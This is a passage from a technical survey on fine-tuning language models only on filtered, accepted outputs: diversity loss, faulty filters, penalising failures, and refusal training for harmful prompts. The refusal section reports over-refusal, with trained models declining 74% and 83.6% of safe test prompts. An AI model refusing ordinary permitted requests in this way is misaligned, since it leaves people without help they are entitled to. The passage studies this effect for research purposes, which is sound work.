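Here Δ is how much more, on average, the demonstrations raise the log-probability of the first response than that of the second, and β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the ratio starts at k = 3, with Δ = 0.5 and no penalty (β = 0), it grows to 4.9, whereas exact filtering would leave it at 3. Self-distillation can therefore narrow the range of solutions even with unlimited samples and a perfect checker.

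Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-1.7B with a path-finding task. Each graph had several valid routes to a target, some short and some long, and each route passed through a different category of named objects, such as birds or fruits. The number of categories in a set of answers shows how many different routes the model used. After training, the self-distilled model found a path on its first try about as reliably as models trained with GRPO. But it used the fewest categories, and extra tries helped it little. It failed completely on graphs where some of the routes had an edge removed. The GRPO models also used a fairly narrow range of routes, and adding a reward for taking different routes widened it considerably.

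Citing Nicolicioiu and colleagues' paper, Robert and Qader write that self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's pass@1 from 71.9% to 73.4% but lowered its pass@16 from 83.6% to 78.5%. The 71.9% and 83.6% are probably the scores of a model trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, rather than scores from before training. The paper's science tests, which use 16 tries per question, compare self-distillation with GRPO. If so, the figures show that self-distillation produced a narrower range of solutions than GRPO did, but not that the model's pass@16 fell five points during training.

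Those science questions are multiple choice, and random guessing among four options would find the right one at least once in 16 tries 99% of the time, so a pass@16 of 78.5% is very low. A model that misses on all 16 tries has settled on wrong options. Robert and Qader add that the self-distilled model had higher token entropy than the GRPO-trained one, meaning its word choices were less predictable, even though it solved fewer questions in 16 tries.

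### When the filter accepts wrong answers

A filter that makes mistakes can also lead a model to settle on wrong answers when it trains only on accepted solutions. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters judge their own GSM8K solutions. Each model reasoned about a solution and labelled it correct or incorrect, and the researchers then fine-tuned the model on the solutions it had approved. Over the rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model's pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k.

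The model filtered its own solutions poorly, raising the share that were correct from about 53% to only 57%. So roughly 43% of the solutions it trained on were wrong, averaged over questions.

Song and colleagues then changed the judge while the 7-billion-parameter model still wrote the solutions. Solution coverage didn't fall over the rounds when they filtered using the true answers, but it fell again when the much larger Qwen-1.5-72B was the judge. Their explanation is that on some questions the model concentrates on a wrong answer that the judge accepts.

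In an invented example, a model answers one question correctly 5% of the time and gives a popular wrong answer 60% of the time. A judge approves the correct answer only half the time because its reasoning is unusual, approves the popular wrong answer 80% of the time, and rejects everything else. Each round of training on the approved answers multiplies the ratio of correct to popular wrong answers by 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. After three rounds, only 2% of the model's answers to this question are correct, and its chance of solving it at least once in 32 tries has dropped from 81% to about 47%. If the judge is right about most other questions, pass@1 across the whole test can still rise.

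Filtering with an answer key would have kept only the correct 5% of samples. If no sample had been correct, the question would have dropped out of the data, which does little direct harm. An imperfect judge keeps such questions in the data with wrong answers attached, so high prompt coverage can be a bad sign if the filter is unreliable.

Better judging helps to some extent. Song and colleagues found that larger judges improved the filtered solutions more, while solutions written by larger models were harder to filter because their errors were harder to spot. Requiring solutions to pass several kinds of check also helped. For Qwen-2-7B, the best single check raised accuracy among approved solutions by 4.7 percentage points, and three checks together raised it by 5.5. However, each added check also rejects some correct solutions, and a hard prompt may have only one or two.

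#### Why diversity can fall under a correct answer check

Wu and colleagues found that diversity declined even when they used correct answer labels. This is compatible with Song and colleagues' result because the two studies measured different things. A model can lose alternative wordings and equations for a problem and still solve it, so its diversity scores drop while pass@k stays the same. Song and colleagues showed that accurate labels prevented a loss of solved problems for one model on one fairly easy dataset, but they didn't show that the model kept all of its ways of solving them.

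The loss of methods may begin to matter on a harder or unfamiliar problem that only one of them can solve, as it did for the self-distilled model on the altered graphs. The loss would also show up sooner on prompts with few accepted outputs. On GSM8K, a model that is right about half the time produces plenty of correct solutions to most questions, so sampling drift has little effect. Accurate labels remove one cause of shrinking coverage, but finite sampling and the overtraining already seen in reinforcement learning remain.

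#### Answer keys that share the model's mistakes

An answer key can also be wrong. Havrilla and colleagues created new maths problems by having one model write a worked answer and a second model write a matching question. They kept problems on which the student model's answer matched the intended one about half the time, expecting these to be neither too easy nor too hard. Adding the new problems to the human data lowered GSM8K accuracy from 41% to between 34% and 38%.

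Many of the intended answers were wrong. For one problem, the correct answer was 100 but the intended answer was 120, and the student gave 120 in 47% of its attempts. Havrilla and colleagues suggest that the models made the same mistakes because they had learned from the same data. Agreement between related models is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right, and filtering by agreement selects for the errors the models share.

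#### Lucky guesses

A filter that checks only final answers accepts lucky guesses even when its answer key is perfect, and on multiple-choice questions with few options, these guesses can outnumber the sound solutions. Suppose a model reasons soundly about a five-option question in 20% of its samples and otherwise picks an option at random. The filter accepts 36% of its samples, and 44% of those are lucky guesses. On a harder question, where the model reasons soundly in only 2% of its samples, 91% of the accepted samples are lucky guesses. The same filter is far more reliable on questions with open-ended numerical answers, because a guess is almost never correct.

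Guessing also inflates both kinds of coverage. With eight samples per question, a model that only guesses would still answer 83% of five-option questions and 99.6% of yes-or-no questions correctly at least once. Those questions would enter the training data and count as covered, even though none of their solutions would be sound.

The obvious remedy is to check the reasoning as well as the answer. In *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models*, Poesia and colleagues used a logic tool that allows a model to write only valid steps in the formal part of its argument. They found the tool critical when models trained on their own reasoning, because it kept the models from learning from invalid steps. The approach requires translating the problem into formal logic, which is possible for logic puzzles but not for most of what people ask a chat model.

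### Reviewers who prefer familiar text

Human reviewers can narrow the range of outputs even when everything they accept is correct. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang and colleagues argued that people tend to prefer text that feels familiar, partly because it is easier to read. To test this, they used existing human ratings to compare responses that annotators had judged equally correct for the same prompt. Annotators tended to rate a response as more helpful if a base language model, one not trained on human preferences, gave it a higher probability.

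Zhang and colleagues model a rating as a response's true quality plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model, where α is the strength of the preference for typical text. Suppose, similarly, that a reviewer in accepted-only training approves equally good responses at a rate proportional to p^α, where p is each response's original probability. One round of exact filtering then makes each response's share proportional to p^(1+α), and k rounds make it proportional to p^(1+kα).

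If one of two equally good responses starts out three times as likely as the other and α is 0.5, the likelier response's share grows from 75% to 84%, 90% and 94% over three rounds. This α is only illustrative, but the direction doesn't depend on it. Unlike sampling drift, this narrowing always favors the more common response. Neither drawing more samples nor fitting the data exactly prevents it.

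This narrowing would also be hard to notice. Reviewers choose among good responses, so average quality scores need not fall, and each approval looks reasonable by itself. The risk is greatest for open-ended requests, such as stories or advice, where many different answers are equally good. The evidence comes from helpfulness ratings, and reviewers who apply a written policy may behave differently. Asking reviewers to approve every response that meets a standard, instead of picking a favorite, should reduce the influence of personal taste.

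### Llama 2 and the loss of earlier skills

Meta's 2023 report on Llama 2 describes the best-known example of a skill weakening between rounds. Meta trained successive versions of its chat model partly by rejection sampling, with reward models as the filter. Up to the third version, the accepted outputs used to train each version came only from the one before it. The models improved overall, but some abilities got worse. For example, the third version had more trouble than earlier ones writing rhyming lines of poetry.

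In later rounds, Meta added the best outputs from all earlier versions to the training data. Meta reports that this considerably improved performance and dealt with the lost skills, but gives no figures. It had found the loss by reading the model's outputs, so the size of the loss is also unknown.

The cause is also uncertain. Rhyming outputs may have become rare in the samples by chance, or the reward model may have scored them too low. Pooling helps in both cases, because a good poem from the first version stays in the data whatever the third version writes. It can't preserve a skill if the filter never accepted an output that showed it. Older outputs also come from weaker models, which is a reason to keep only the best of them.

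Robert and Qader describe a similar safeguard in reinforcement learning, called DPH-RL. Before training, the developer separates the problems the base model can already solve from the rest. The method penalizes the model for dropping answers the base model would have given to the solved problems, but applies no such penalty on the rest, so the model can explore freely there. A developer using accepted-only training could get much of the same protection by saving the first round's accepted outputs and mixing them into every later round.

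## What the rejected outputs could have taught

Mixing in saved outputs from earlier rounds protects solutions the model has already found, but the developer still discards every response that fails the filter. The developer could instead train the model to write those responses less often. In practice, this affects the remaining correct solutions differently than training on successes does.

### One update on three answers

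Suppose a model has three ways of answering a question. It writes correct solution A 50% of the time, correct solution B 10% of the time and wrong answer W 40% of the time. The model computes a score for each option, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Fine-tuning on one sampled answer shifts the logits in the direction

$$\Delta z_v=\begin{cases}1-\pi_v & \text{if } v \text{ is the sampled answer}\\ -\pi_v & \text{for every other answer}\end{cases}$$

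where π_v is the current probability of answer v. Penalizing an answer reverses the signs. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, derive these shifts for single tokens. Their version also multiplies them by the sampled token's probability, which changes the size of the step but not its direction.

With a step size of 1, rewarding A raises its logit by 0.5 and lowers B's by 0.1 and W's by 0.4. Penalizing W lowers its logit by 0.6 and raises A's by 0.5 and B's by 0.1.

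| | A (correct) | B (correct) | W (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| After rewarding A | 69.7% | 7.6% | 22.7% |
| After penalizing W | 71.4% | 9.6% | 19.0% |
| After rewarding B | 37.1% | 30.1% | 32.8% |

Rewarding A lowers the probability of every other answer, right or wrong, so B loses almost a quarter of its probability. Penalizing W leaves B's probability nearly unchanged. B's logit goes up, but A's goes up by more, because a penalty moves probability mostly to answers that are already likely. Exact filtering would have raised the probabilities of A and B by the same factor, to 83% and 17%.

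The model writes B on one try in ten, and rewarding B on that try triples its probability. Averaged over everything the model might write, rewarding correct answers and penalizing wrong ones produce the same update, because the probabilities of a right answer and a wrong answer add up to 1, so the change that raises one fastest also lowers the other fastest. Both average updates raise A's logit by 0.2 and B's by 0.04, and lower W's by 0.24.

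The two methods therefore differ mainly because real training uses a few samples at a time. Under accepted-only training, B becomes more or less likely depending on whether it appears in those samples, the same drift that shrinks the range of solutions over repeated rounds. A penalty on W has the same effect on A and B regardless of which of them the model also wrote. Penalties also stop once the model answers a question correctly every time, whereas accepted-only training keeps favoring whichever solutions appear.

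### What entropy measures

Researchers usually track this narrowing with entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about what to write next. For a single choice it is

$$H=-\sum_v \pi_v\log\pi_v$$

which is zero if the model always picks the same option and 1.10 if it picks evenly among three. For text, researchers average it over the tokens of a response. The example starts at 0.94.

Rewarding A lowers the entropy to 0.78, while rewarding B raises it to 1.09. Accepted-only training tends to lower entropy because it mostly rewards answers the model was already likely to give.

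*UloRL* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the decline in entropy to tokens in correct responses that the model already predicts with at least 99% probability. One update barely changes such a token's probability, but a long response can contain thousands of these tokens. Excluding them from training made entropy rise instead of fall in three Qwen3 models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. Entropy kept rising, which can also destabilize training, so the final method excludes the tokens only while entropy is below a target. The tests used reinforcement learning, but a developer could try the same rule in accepted-only training because it doesn't require failed responses.

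Entropy can fall without the model losing correct solutions. Penalizing W also lowers the entropy to 0.78, with little harm to B. Exact filtering lowers it to 0.45 and keeps both correct solutions in their original ratio. Some of an untrained model's uncertainty is between right and wrong answers, and training is supposed to remove it. A developer therefore needs pass@k to check whether correct solutions have disappeared as well.

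### Training on successes or failures alone

Zhu and colleagues tested the two kinds of update separately. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, drawing eight responses per problem from the current model. One copy learned only from correct responses and another only from incorrect ones. A third learned from both, with correct responses weighted a tenth as much as incorrect ones. The researchers then drew 256 responses to each test problem.

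| Training | MATH: pass@1 | MATH: pass@256 | AIME 2025: pass@1 | AIME 2025: pass@256 | AMC23: pass@1 | AMC23: pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% | 41.0% | 100% |
| Correct responses only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% | 62.6% | 92.5% |
| Incorrect responses only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% | 60.9% | 100% |
| Both, correct at one-tenth weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% | 62.0% | 97.5% |
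| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% | 61.7% | 97.5% |

Training on correct responses alone raised pass@1 on MATH by 11 points, but with four tries per problem, the model solved fewer problems than the untrained one. With 256 tries, it left 8.8% of the problems unsolved, compared with 3.1% for the untrained model. Training on incorrect responses alone raised pass@1 slightly more and didn't reduce pass@256.

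The MATH results are the most reliable of the three. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the difference between 46.7% and 43.3% is one problem. Estimating pass@256 from exactly 256 responses also leaves no extra samples to average over.

In the incorrect-only run, the model became much more accurate without training on any correct answers. It could already solve most of the problems some of the time, so making wrong answers less likely was enough to make right ones more common. Zhu and colleagues also explain why the penalties did little damage to the model's general abilities. A wrong solution is still mostly ordinary language and valid algebra, which the model predicts with high confidence. The penalty on a token shrinks as its probability approaches 1, so the probabilities of these tokens barely change.

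Entropy on the test problems followed the same pattern as coverage. It dropped quickly under correct-only training and stayed close to the untrained model's level under incorrect-only training, with GRPO in between.

Correct-only training did worse still on Qwen3-4B. This model can reason at length before answering, and scores 94.5% on MATH when it does, but Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it with that mode switched off. Incorrect-only training raised its MATH score to 94.0%, and GRPO raised it to 93.9%. Correct-only training brought no improvement and lowered pass@k on MATH and AMC23. They suggest it reinforced the model's usual way of answering without the long reasoning, at the expense of a better way the model was already capable of.

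The researchers report that performance declined noticeably after hundreds of steps of training only with penalties for incorrect responses, but not when they added correct responses at low weight.

#### Results on other models

*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on three models and found that the effects depend heavily on the starting model. It compared each one-sided method with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that learns from both correct and incorrect responses.

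- On Qwen2.5-7B-Math, either kind of response alone improved the training reward, but both together improved it more. Incorrect-only training matched DAPO on pass@32 and did not beat it.
- On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned long reasoning from a stronger model, either kind alone made the model worse, and the damage grew as training went on.
- On Qwen3-8B-Base, correct-only training taught the model to guess answers without working them out. Incorrect-only training made no steady progress, and the model eventually wrote garbled text.

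The disagreement over Qwen's maths model is small. Zhu and colleagues reported an advantage over GRPO of less than two points on MATH at 32 tries, so a finding of "comparable" there is close to theirs. The results for the other two models are a more serious problem for penalty-only training. Tang and colleagues attribute the garbled text to repeated penalties on likely tokens, which keep moving probability to other tokens until irrelevant ones become common.

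They also counted how many short word sequences in each response had never appeared earlier in training. Training only on incorrect responses produced the most new sequences, and training only on correct ones produced the fewest. They interpret new sequences as exploration of new reasoning, but garbled text would also score highly on this measure, so it needs some caution.

Both papers favor training on correct and incorrect responses together and giving the incorrect ones more weight. On Qwen2.5-7B-Math, Tang and colleagues got their best validation results when they weighted correct responses half as heavily as incorrect ones, while Zhu and colleagues weighted them one-tenth as heavily. These ratios aren't directly comparable, because DAPO already adjusts the weights by how often the model succeeds. If one response in eight is correct, it gets about seven times the weight of each incorrect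 one before any further scaling.

### How close accepted-only training comes to GRPO

Xiong and colleagues provide the best evidence that a developer can train without the failed responses. They ran RAFT on a large set of maths problems, with four responses per prompt, and compared it with several reinforcement-learning methods. The scores below are average accuracy across MATH500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench, with 16 responses per problem. Reinforce, the basic method, rewards correct responses and penalizes incorrect ones by the same amount.

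| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Reinforce | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ still trains only on correct responses, but it adds importance sampling and clipping, two corrections that GRPO also uses. A developer normally makes several updates from one batch of samples, so by the later updates the samples come from a slightly outdated version of the model. Importance sampling corrects for this by multiplying each token's contribution by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the model generated it. Clipping stops rewarding a token once that ratio has risen too far. Importance sampling without clipping did worse than plain RAFT.

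These corrections account for 3.8 points of GRPO's 4.0-point lead over plain RAFT on Qwen, and 1.7 points of its 2.5-point lead on Llama. Most of the lead therefore came from handling outdated samples better, and training on failed responses could account for only the small remainder.

RAFT++ also learned faster at first, but its progress slowed after about 100 iterations, as its entropy settled at a low level, and GRPO then overtook it. Xiong and colleagues conclude that failed responses help mainly by keeping the model's outputs varied, so that it continues to find new solutions.

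Training can get part of that benefit without failed outputs. The usual clipping rule stops rewarding increases in a token's probability once it has risen by 20%, so a token at 50% can reach 60%, but a rare token at 1% can reach only 1.2%. When Xiong and colleagues raised the limit to 28% on Llama, entropy became more stable and RAFT++ did better later in training.

These results are consistent with Zhu and colleagues' finding that correct-only training reduces coverage. Average accuracy over 16 responses estimates pass@1, and on pass@1 Zhu and colleagues' correct-only model was also within about two points of GRPO on MATH and slightly ahead on the other two tests. At 256 tries, it was 4.3 points behind GRPO on MATH, but Xiong and colleagues didn't make that comparison.

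Their version of RAFT also draws new samples from the latest model at every iteration. Many developers sample only once or over a few rounds, and accepted-only training done that way performed well behind GRPO in Chaudhry's counting experiment.

### When every sample fails

Failed responses are most plentiful on hard prompts, so it might seem that penalties would rescue the prompts that accepted-only training drops. Usually they don't. GRPO scores each response by

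$$\text{score}_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

where r_i is the reward for response i, r̄ is the average reward for that prompt's responses and s is their standard deviation. If all the responses fail, they all earn the same reward, each differs from the average by zero, and the prompt contributes nothing. DAPO makes this explicit by training only on prompts with at least one correct and one incorrect response.

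Reinforce does penalize failures on such prompts, but a penalty doesn't show the model which answer is right. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 60% of the time, another wrong answer 39.9% of the time and the right answer 0.1% of the time. A unit step that penalizes the more common wrong answer lowers it to 40.3% and raises the other wrong answer to 59.6%, while the right answer rises only from 0.1000% to 0.1003%. Most of the lost probability goes to the answer the model already favored next, so the penalty helps when that answer is right but is almost useless when the right answer is much less likely.

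These penalties can also do harm. Xiong and colleagues found that Reinforce's training reward on Llama improved more when they removed prompts with only wrong responses than when they removed prompts with only right ones. They suggest that penalties on the all-wrong prompts vary a lot and push the model in misleading directions. The harm from these prompts explains most of GRPO's lead over Reinforce, but not its lead over RAFT, which, like GRPO, never trains on them.

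Penalising an output teaches a model more when there are few alternatives. Ruling out "yes" on a yes-or-no question leaves only "no". A harmful output may be a useful negative example for a similar reason, since the model can always decline instead. An open-ended maths problem has far more wrong answers than a developer could rule out, so penalising one of them teaches the model less.

### Training on the sound parts of failed runs

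A response can fail because of one bad step among many good ones, and penalizing the whole response discourages the good steps too. A software agent's run, for example, may involve dozens of edits and commands. In the dataset that Slinko and colleagues used, 61% of about 25,000 runs had failed. They checked 20 runs by hand and found that at most 24% of the steps in failed runs were mistakes.

Their method, Step Rejection Fine-Tuning, works as follows:

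1. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, reads each failed run and labels every step as good, unnecessary or harmful. It isn't told whether the run succeeded.
2. The developer leaves the harmful steps in the text but removes them from the loss, so the student model sees each mistake without learning to make it.
3. The student trains on the remaining steps of the failed runs, together with all the steps of the successful ones.

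They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on runs from a stronger teacher and tested it seven times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues.

| Training data | Issues resolved | Resolved in at least one of 7 tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | – |
| 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed runs | 28.5% | 43.8% |
| 5,000 successful runs | 30.9% | 45.8% |
| 5,000 successful runs and 5,000 failed runs without harmful steps | 32.2% | 45.8% |

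Discarding the failed runs gained 2.4 points over training on everything, and removing only their harmful steps gained 3.7. Removing only the harmful steps therefore beat ordinary accepted-only training by 1.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 2.3. The recovered steps made the model more reliable but didn't change its coverage, the share of issues resolved at least once in seven tries.

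The accepted-only model trained on 5,000 of the dataset's almost 10,000 successful runs. Adding 5,000 more successes might have helped as much as adding the failures, so the result is most relevant to developers who have already used all their successes.

The critic's labels were also often wrong. Judged against human labels, it found only 28% of the harmful steps, and about 40% of the steps it labeled harmful were not. Successful runs contain mistakes too, but when Slinko and colleagues also removed the steps labeled harmful from those runs, the score fell from 32.2% to 29.4%. Better labels might improve the method considerably and allow it to be used on successful runs as well.

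Other developers have had better results with a narrower definition of a mistake. *SWE-Lego* (2026) searches expert runs for terminal error messages and excludes the responses that caused them when computing the loss. It keeps responses whose errors arise while the agent reproduces a bug or runs tests, since those errors are a normal part of the work. This improved performance by more than two points. The method may work on successful runs because an error message is more reliable evidence of a mistake than another model's opinion. However, it can't detect a bad edit that produces no error message.

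*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a similar rule to badly formatted commands. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct attempted each task ten times, and the researchers fine-tuned it on its 6,548 successful runs, excluding those commands from the loss. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 11% to about 20%. The researchers didn't compare this with training on the same runs with the commands included in the loss, so most of the gain may come from ordinary accepted-only training.

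### Joining failed attempts to a correct one

A maths solution can be hard to divide into good and bad steps, because everything after an early mistake may depend on it. TrajFusion, the method introduced in *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (Deng, Tong and colleagues, 2026), keeps failed solutions whole and places them before a correct one, so the training text reads like someone trying, noticing an error and starting again.

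Rejection sampling discards a model's incorrect solutions. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct sampled solutions to DeepMath, a large set of difficult problems, it solved about 40% of the problems almost every time and failed about 18% almost every time. Harder problems tended to produce a wider range of wrong answers, but on some the model kept giving the same wrong answer, which suggests a fixed misunderstanding.

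TrajFusion draws 16 solutions to each problem and uses both patterns to decide how many failures to include:

$$k(x)=\min\bigl(k_{\max},\ \lfloor\alpha\,r(x)\,u(x)\rfloor\bigr)$$

Here r(x) is the share of solutions that failed, u(x) is the number of different wrong answers, and α and k_max are settings. When α is 1, a problem with 12 failures and four different wrong answers gets three failed attempts. If all 12 failures gave the same answer, it would get none. The method takes the shortest solution for each of the most common wrong answers, follows each with a fixed comment marking the change of approach, and ends with a correct solution.

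Deng and colleagues compared this with accepted-only training on the same problems and correct solutions. With 15,000 training examples, average accuracy over six maths benchmarks rose from 27.9% to 34.0% for Llama3-8B and from 45.8% to 48.8% for DeepSeekMath-7B. With 100,000 examples, the gains were about 2.5 and 2 percentage points.

Llama3-8B learned more from varied errors than from repeated ones. With the number of failed attempts held equal, it scored 43.2% on MATH when the attempts were chosen to have different wrong answers, and 40.7% when they repeated the most common wrong answer. The improvement therefore probably didn't come only from longer training text. Allowing up to four failed attempts per problem worked better than allowing one, but allowing six brought no further improvement.

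Unlike Slinko and colleagues' method, TrajFusion includes the mistakes in the loss, so the model learns to write wrong attempts as well as to abandon them. Early in training, the TrajFusion model's responses were longer than those of the model trained only on accepted outputs, and some of its advantage may come from room for a second attempt in one response. The paper reports accuracy on a single try and doesn't measure pass@k for large k.

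TrajFusion also needs a correct solution to end on, so it excludes every problem for which all 16 samples failed. This removes the hardest prompts from the training data, as accepted-only training does.

### Fine-tuning on failures directly

In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate failed solutions without penalising, correcting or removing the bad steps. Qwen3-8B wrote solutions to maths problems, and the researchers made two datasets of equal size from them, one with only correct solutions and the other with only incorrect ones. They fine-tuned five student models on each dataset. The table shows average scores on four maths tests and on three tests of general reasoning and knowledge.

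| Student | Maths: trained on correct | Maths: trained on failed | General: trained on correct | General: trained on failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.6% | 37.2% | 41.5% | 52.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.5% | 53.5% | 51.4% | 66.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.2% | 63.8% | 65.9% | 75.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0% | 74.1% | 71.3% | 81.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 19.7% | 20.5% | 36.7% | 51.1% |

Training on failed solutions worked about as well as training on correct ones for maths, except with the 14-billion-parameter model, and much better for general reasoning. Models trained on failed solutions also had higher entropy and used words such as "wait" and "maybe" more often. Tian and colleagues argue that failed solutions still contain much valid reasoning, and that their greater variety compared with successful ones makes it harder for the student model to memorize a narrow template.

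Another possible explanation is that the filter rejected many sound maths solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the failures by type of error and put 2,599 of the 3,660 maths failures in a category called "Evaluation System", which may mean that the answer check was at fault. If so, the experiment would partly show what a developer loses by using too strict a filter.

The researchers ran the same comparison with solutions to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where only 23% of the failures fell into that category. Training on failures again helped the smaller students on the subject they hadn't trained on, raising maths scores by three to four points more than training on correct solutions. The advantage disappeared for students with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The two sets of questions differ in many other ways, so this doesn't settle whether mislabelled solutions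 caused the larger gains.

A developer can train on correct and failed solutions together. Qwen2.5-7B scored 52.7% on maths and 65.6% on general reasoning after training on both kinds of maths solution. When Tian and colleagues gave more weight to examples whose loss was falling slowly, the scores rose to 55.2% and 67.3%. Early in training, most of these examples were failed solutions.

This seems to contradict the results for software agents, where adding unfiltered failures made the model worse. One likely reason for the difference is that Slinko and colleagues tested their agent on the same kind of task it had trained on, while Tian and colleagues found their large gains on subjects outside the training data. Even those gains came from training on the failures of a capable teacher whose reasoning was mostly sound. A weak model's failures on its hardest prompts may contain much less worth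 imitating.

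## How refusals differ from failed solutions, and which harmful prompts still drop out

Developers who collect refusals by sampling and filtering still lose some harmful prompts, almost a fifth of them in one audit. Harmful prompts should be easier to keep than maths problems, because the model can always decline. When a model fails every attempt at a maths problem, the developer must either find something useful in the failures or get a solution from elsewhere.

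### What changes when the accepted output is a refusal

The same refusal can fit thousands of prompts, while a correct solution fits only one problem. This makes a missing refusal easy to replace and helps training on some prompts carry over to others. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation, with no other kind of harm in the training data. Its rate of unsafe responses on three general sets of harmful requests still fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. A harmful prompt that drops out of the data may therefore still get a refusal after training. The refusals also carried over to harmless prompts, and the model refused 74% of the safe prompts in XSTest.

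Whether a model refuses depends more on willingness than on ability. Before training, Qwen3-8B refused only 9.47% of the political test prompts. With an instruction to refuse, it declined about 80% of similar training prompts on the first attempt. No general instruction raises a model's success rate on hard proofs this much. Showing the model the final answer can help, but someone has to know the answer to each problem, whereas the same instruction to refuse can be used with every harmful prompt.

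A safety filter is also easy to satisfy. A stock answer would fail nearly every maths problem, but a stock refusal passes a filter that checks only for harmful content, even when the prompt is harmless. A model that refused everything would therefore have complete prompt coverage and be useless. DirectRefusal, a method that trains a model on refusals that follow a fixed piece of reasoning, comes close to producing such a model. In the ThinkSafe paper, Lee and colleagues tested it on Qwen3-0.6B and found that harmful responses to StrongREJECT prompts fell from 66.45% to 11.82%, the lowest rate of the six methods compared, but the model also refused 83.6% of XSTest's safe prompts.

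If a maths problem drops out of training, the model misses a chance to improve, but its wrong answers to that problem are only useless. A harmful answer is behavior the developer wants to remove, and training only on accepted outputs reduces it only indirectly, by making refusals more likely. If a harmful prompt drops out, the harmful answer stays as likely as before unless refusals learned on other prompts carry over.

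Deciding what to accept is also harder for refusals than for solutions, which anyone can check against an answer key with the same result. Under a policy against political manipulation, for example, reviewers must judge whether a request is for manipulation or for ordinary campaign writing, and two careful reviewers may disagree.

### Steering a model into refusing

ThinkSafe relies on the gap between what a model is willing to refuse and what it can refuse. It works as follows:

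1. Place an instruction before each harmful prompt, telling the model that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse.
2. Sample one response to each of these prompts, and one to each harmless prompt without the instruction.
3. Discard every response that the guard model Llama-Guard-3 labels unsafe.
4. Delete the instruction and fine-tune the model on the remaining prompts and responses.

The instruction acts as a hint because it reveals that the request is harmful, which the trained model will have to recognise unaided. With maths hints, telling the model to derive the result first removed most of the damage. Lee and colleagues tried something similar on Qwen3-0.6B, instructing it to evaluate the request's risks or examine its intent before refusing. Models trained on those responses were less safe than models trained on responses to the plain instruction. The researchers suggest that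 the additional task weakened the instruction to refuse. Moving the plain instruction to the end of the prompt made little difference.

#### How far steering changes the accepted outputs

Steering makes accepted outputs more common, but it can also change their relative probabilities. For example, it can change how often a model responds to a harmful prompt with a plain refusal rather than a refusal that suggests a safe alternative, even though both are acceptable.

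| Response | Probability without the instruction | Probability with the instruction | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal | 1.5% | 72% | 48 times |
| Refusal with an alternative | 0.5% | 8% | 16 times |
| Harmful answer | 98% | 20% | – |

The acceptance rate rises from 2% to 80%. But the plain refusal's share of accepted outputs also rises, from 75% to 90%, because the instruction favors it.

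To bound this distortion, let p be the original model's distribution and π the distribution with the instruction. Let w(y) = π(y|x)/p(y|x) be the factor by which the instruction changes the probability of response y. Averaged over the original model's accepted outputs, this factor is m, which equals the steered acceptance rate divided by the unsteered one. Let V be the variance of w over the same outputs, divided by m². Then

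$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^+\,\|\,p^+)\le \log(1+V)$$

where the plus signs mark the distributions of accepted outputs. The proof has three steps. On accepted outputs, π⁺/p⁺ equals w/m, so the divergence is the average of log(w/m) over π⁺. The average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average. And the average of w/m over π⁺ equals the average of (w/m)² over p⁺, which is 1 + V.

In the example, m is 40 and V is 0.12, so the bound is 0.113, while the actual divergence is 0.072. Both are small compared with the divergence of at least 3.91 that any distribution of accepted outputs would have at an acceptance rate of 2%. If the instruction had multiplied the probability of each refusal by 40, V would have been zero. If it had instead brought out a stock phrase that the model almost never used without the instruction, V would have been much larger, however high the acceptance rate.

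Lee and colleagues use the bound to compare steering with data from a teacher model. Averaged over harmful and harmless prompts, ThinkSafe's accepted outputs stay closer to the original model than the teacher's do if the teacher's mismatch with the model's own accepted outputs is greater than the distortion from steering. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this condition holds for a given pair of models.

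As indirect evidence, ThinkSafe reports that its data had a perplexity of 1.55 under the original Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 7.35 for STAR-1, a dataset built with a larger teacher. Repetitive refusals would also lower perplexity, so this measure can't show that steering preserved the mix of refusals.

#### Results across seven models

The table shows ThinkSafe's results for Qwen3 models and for DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. HarmBench is a set of harmful requests. The reasoning score is the average accuracy on four maths and science tests.

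| Model | Harmful prompts dropped | HarmBench harmful responses: before | HarmBench harmful responses: after | Reasoning: before | Reasoning: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 4.84% | 68.4% | 40.4% | 45.0% | 44.0% |
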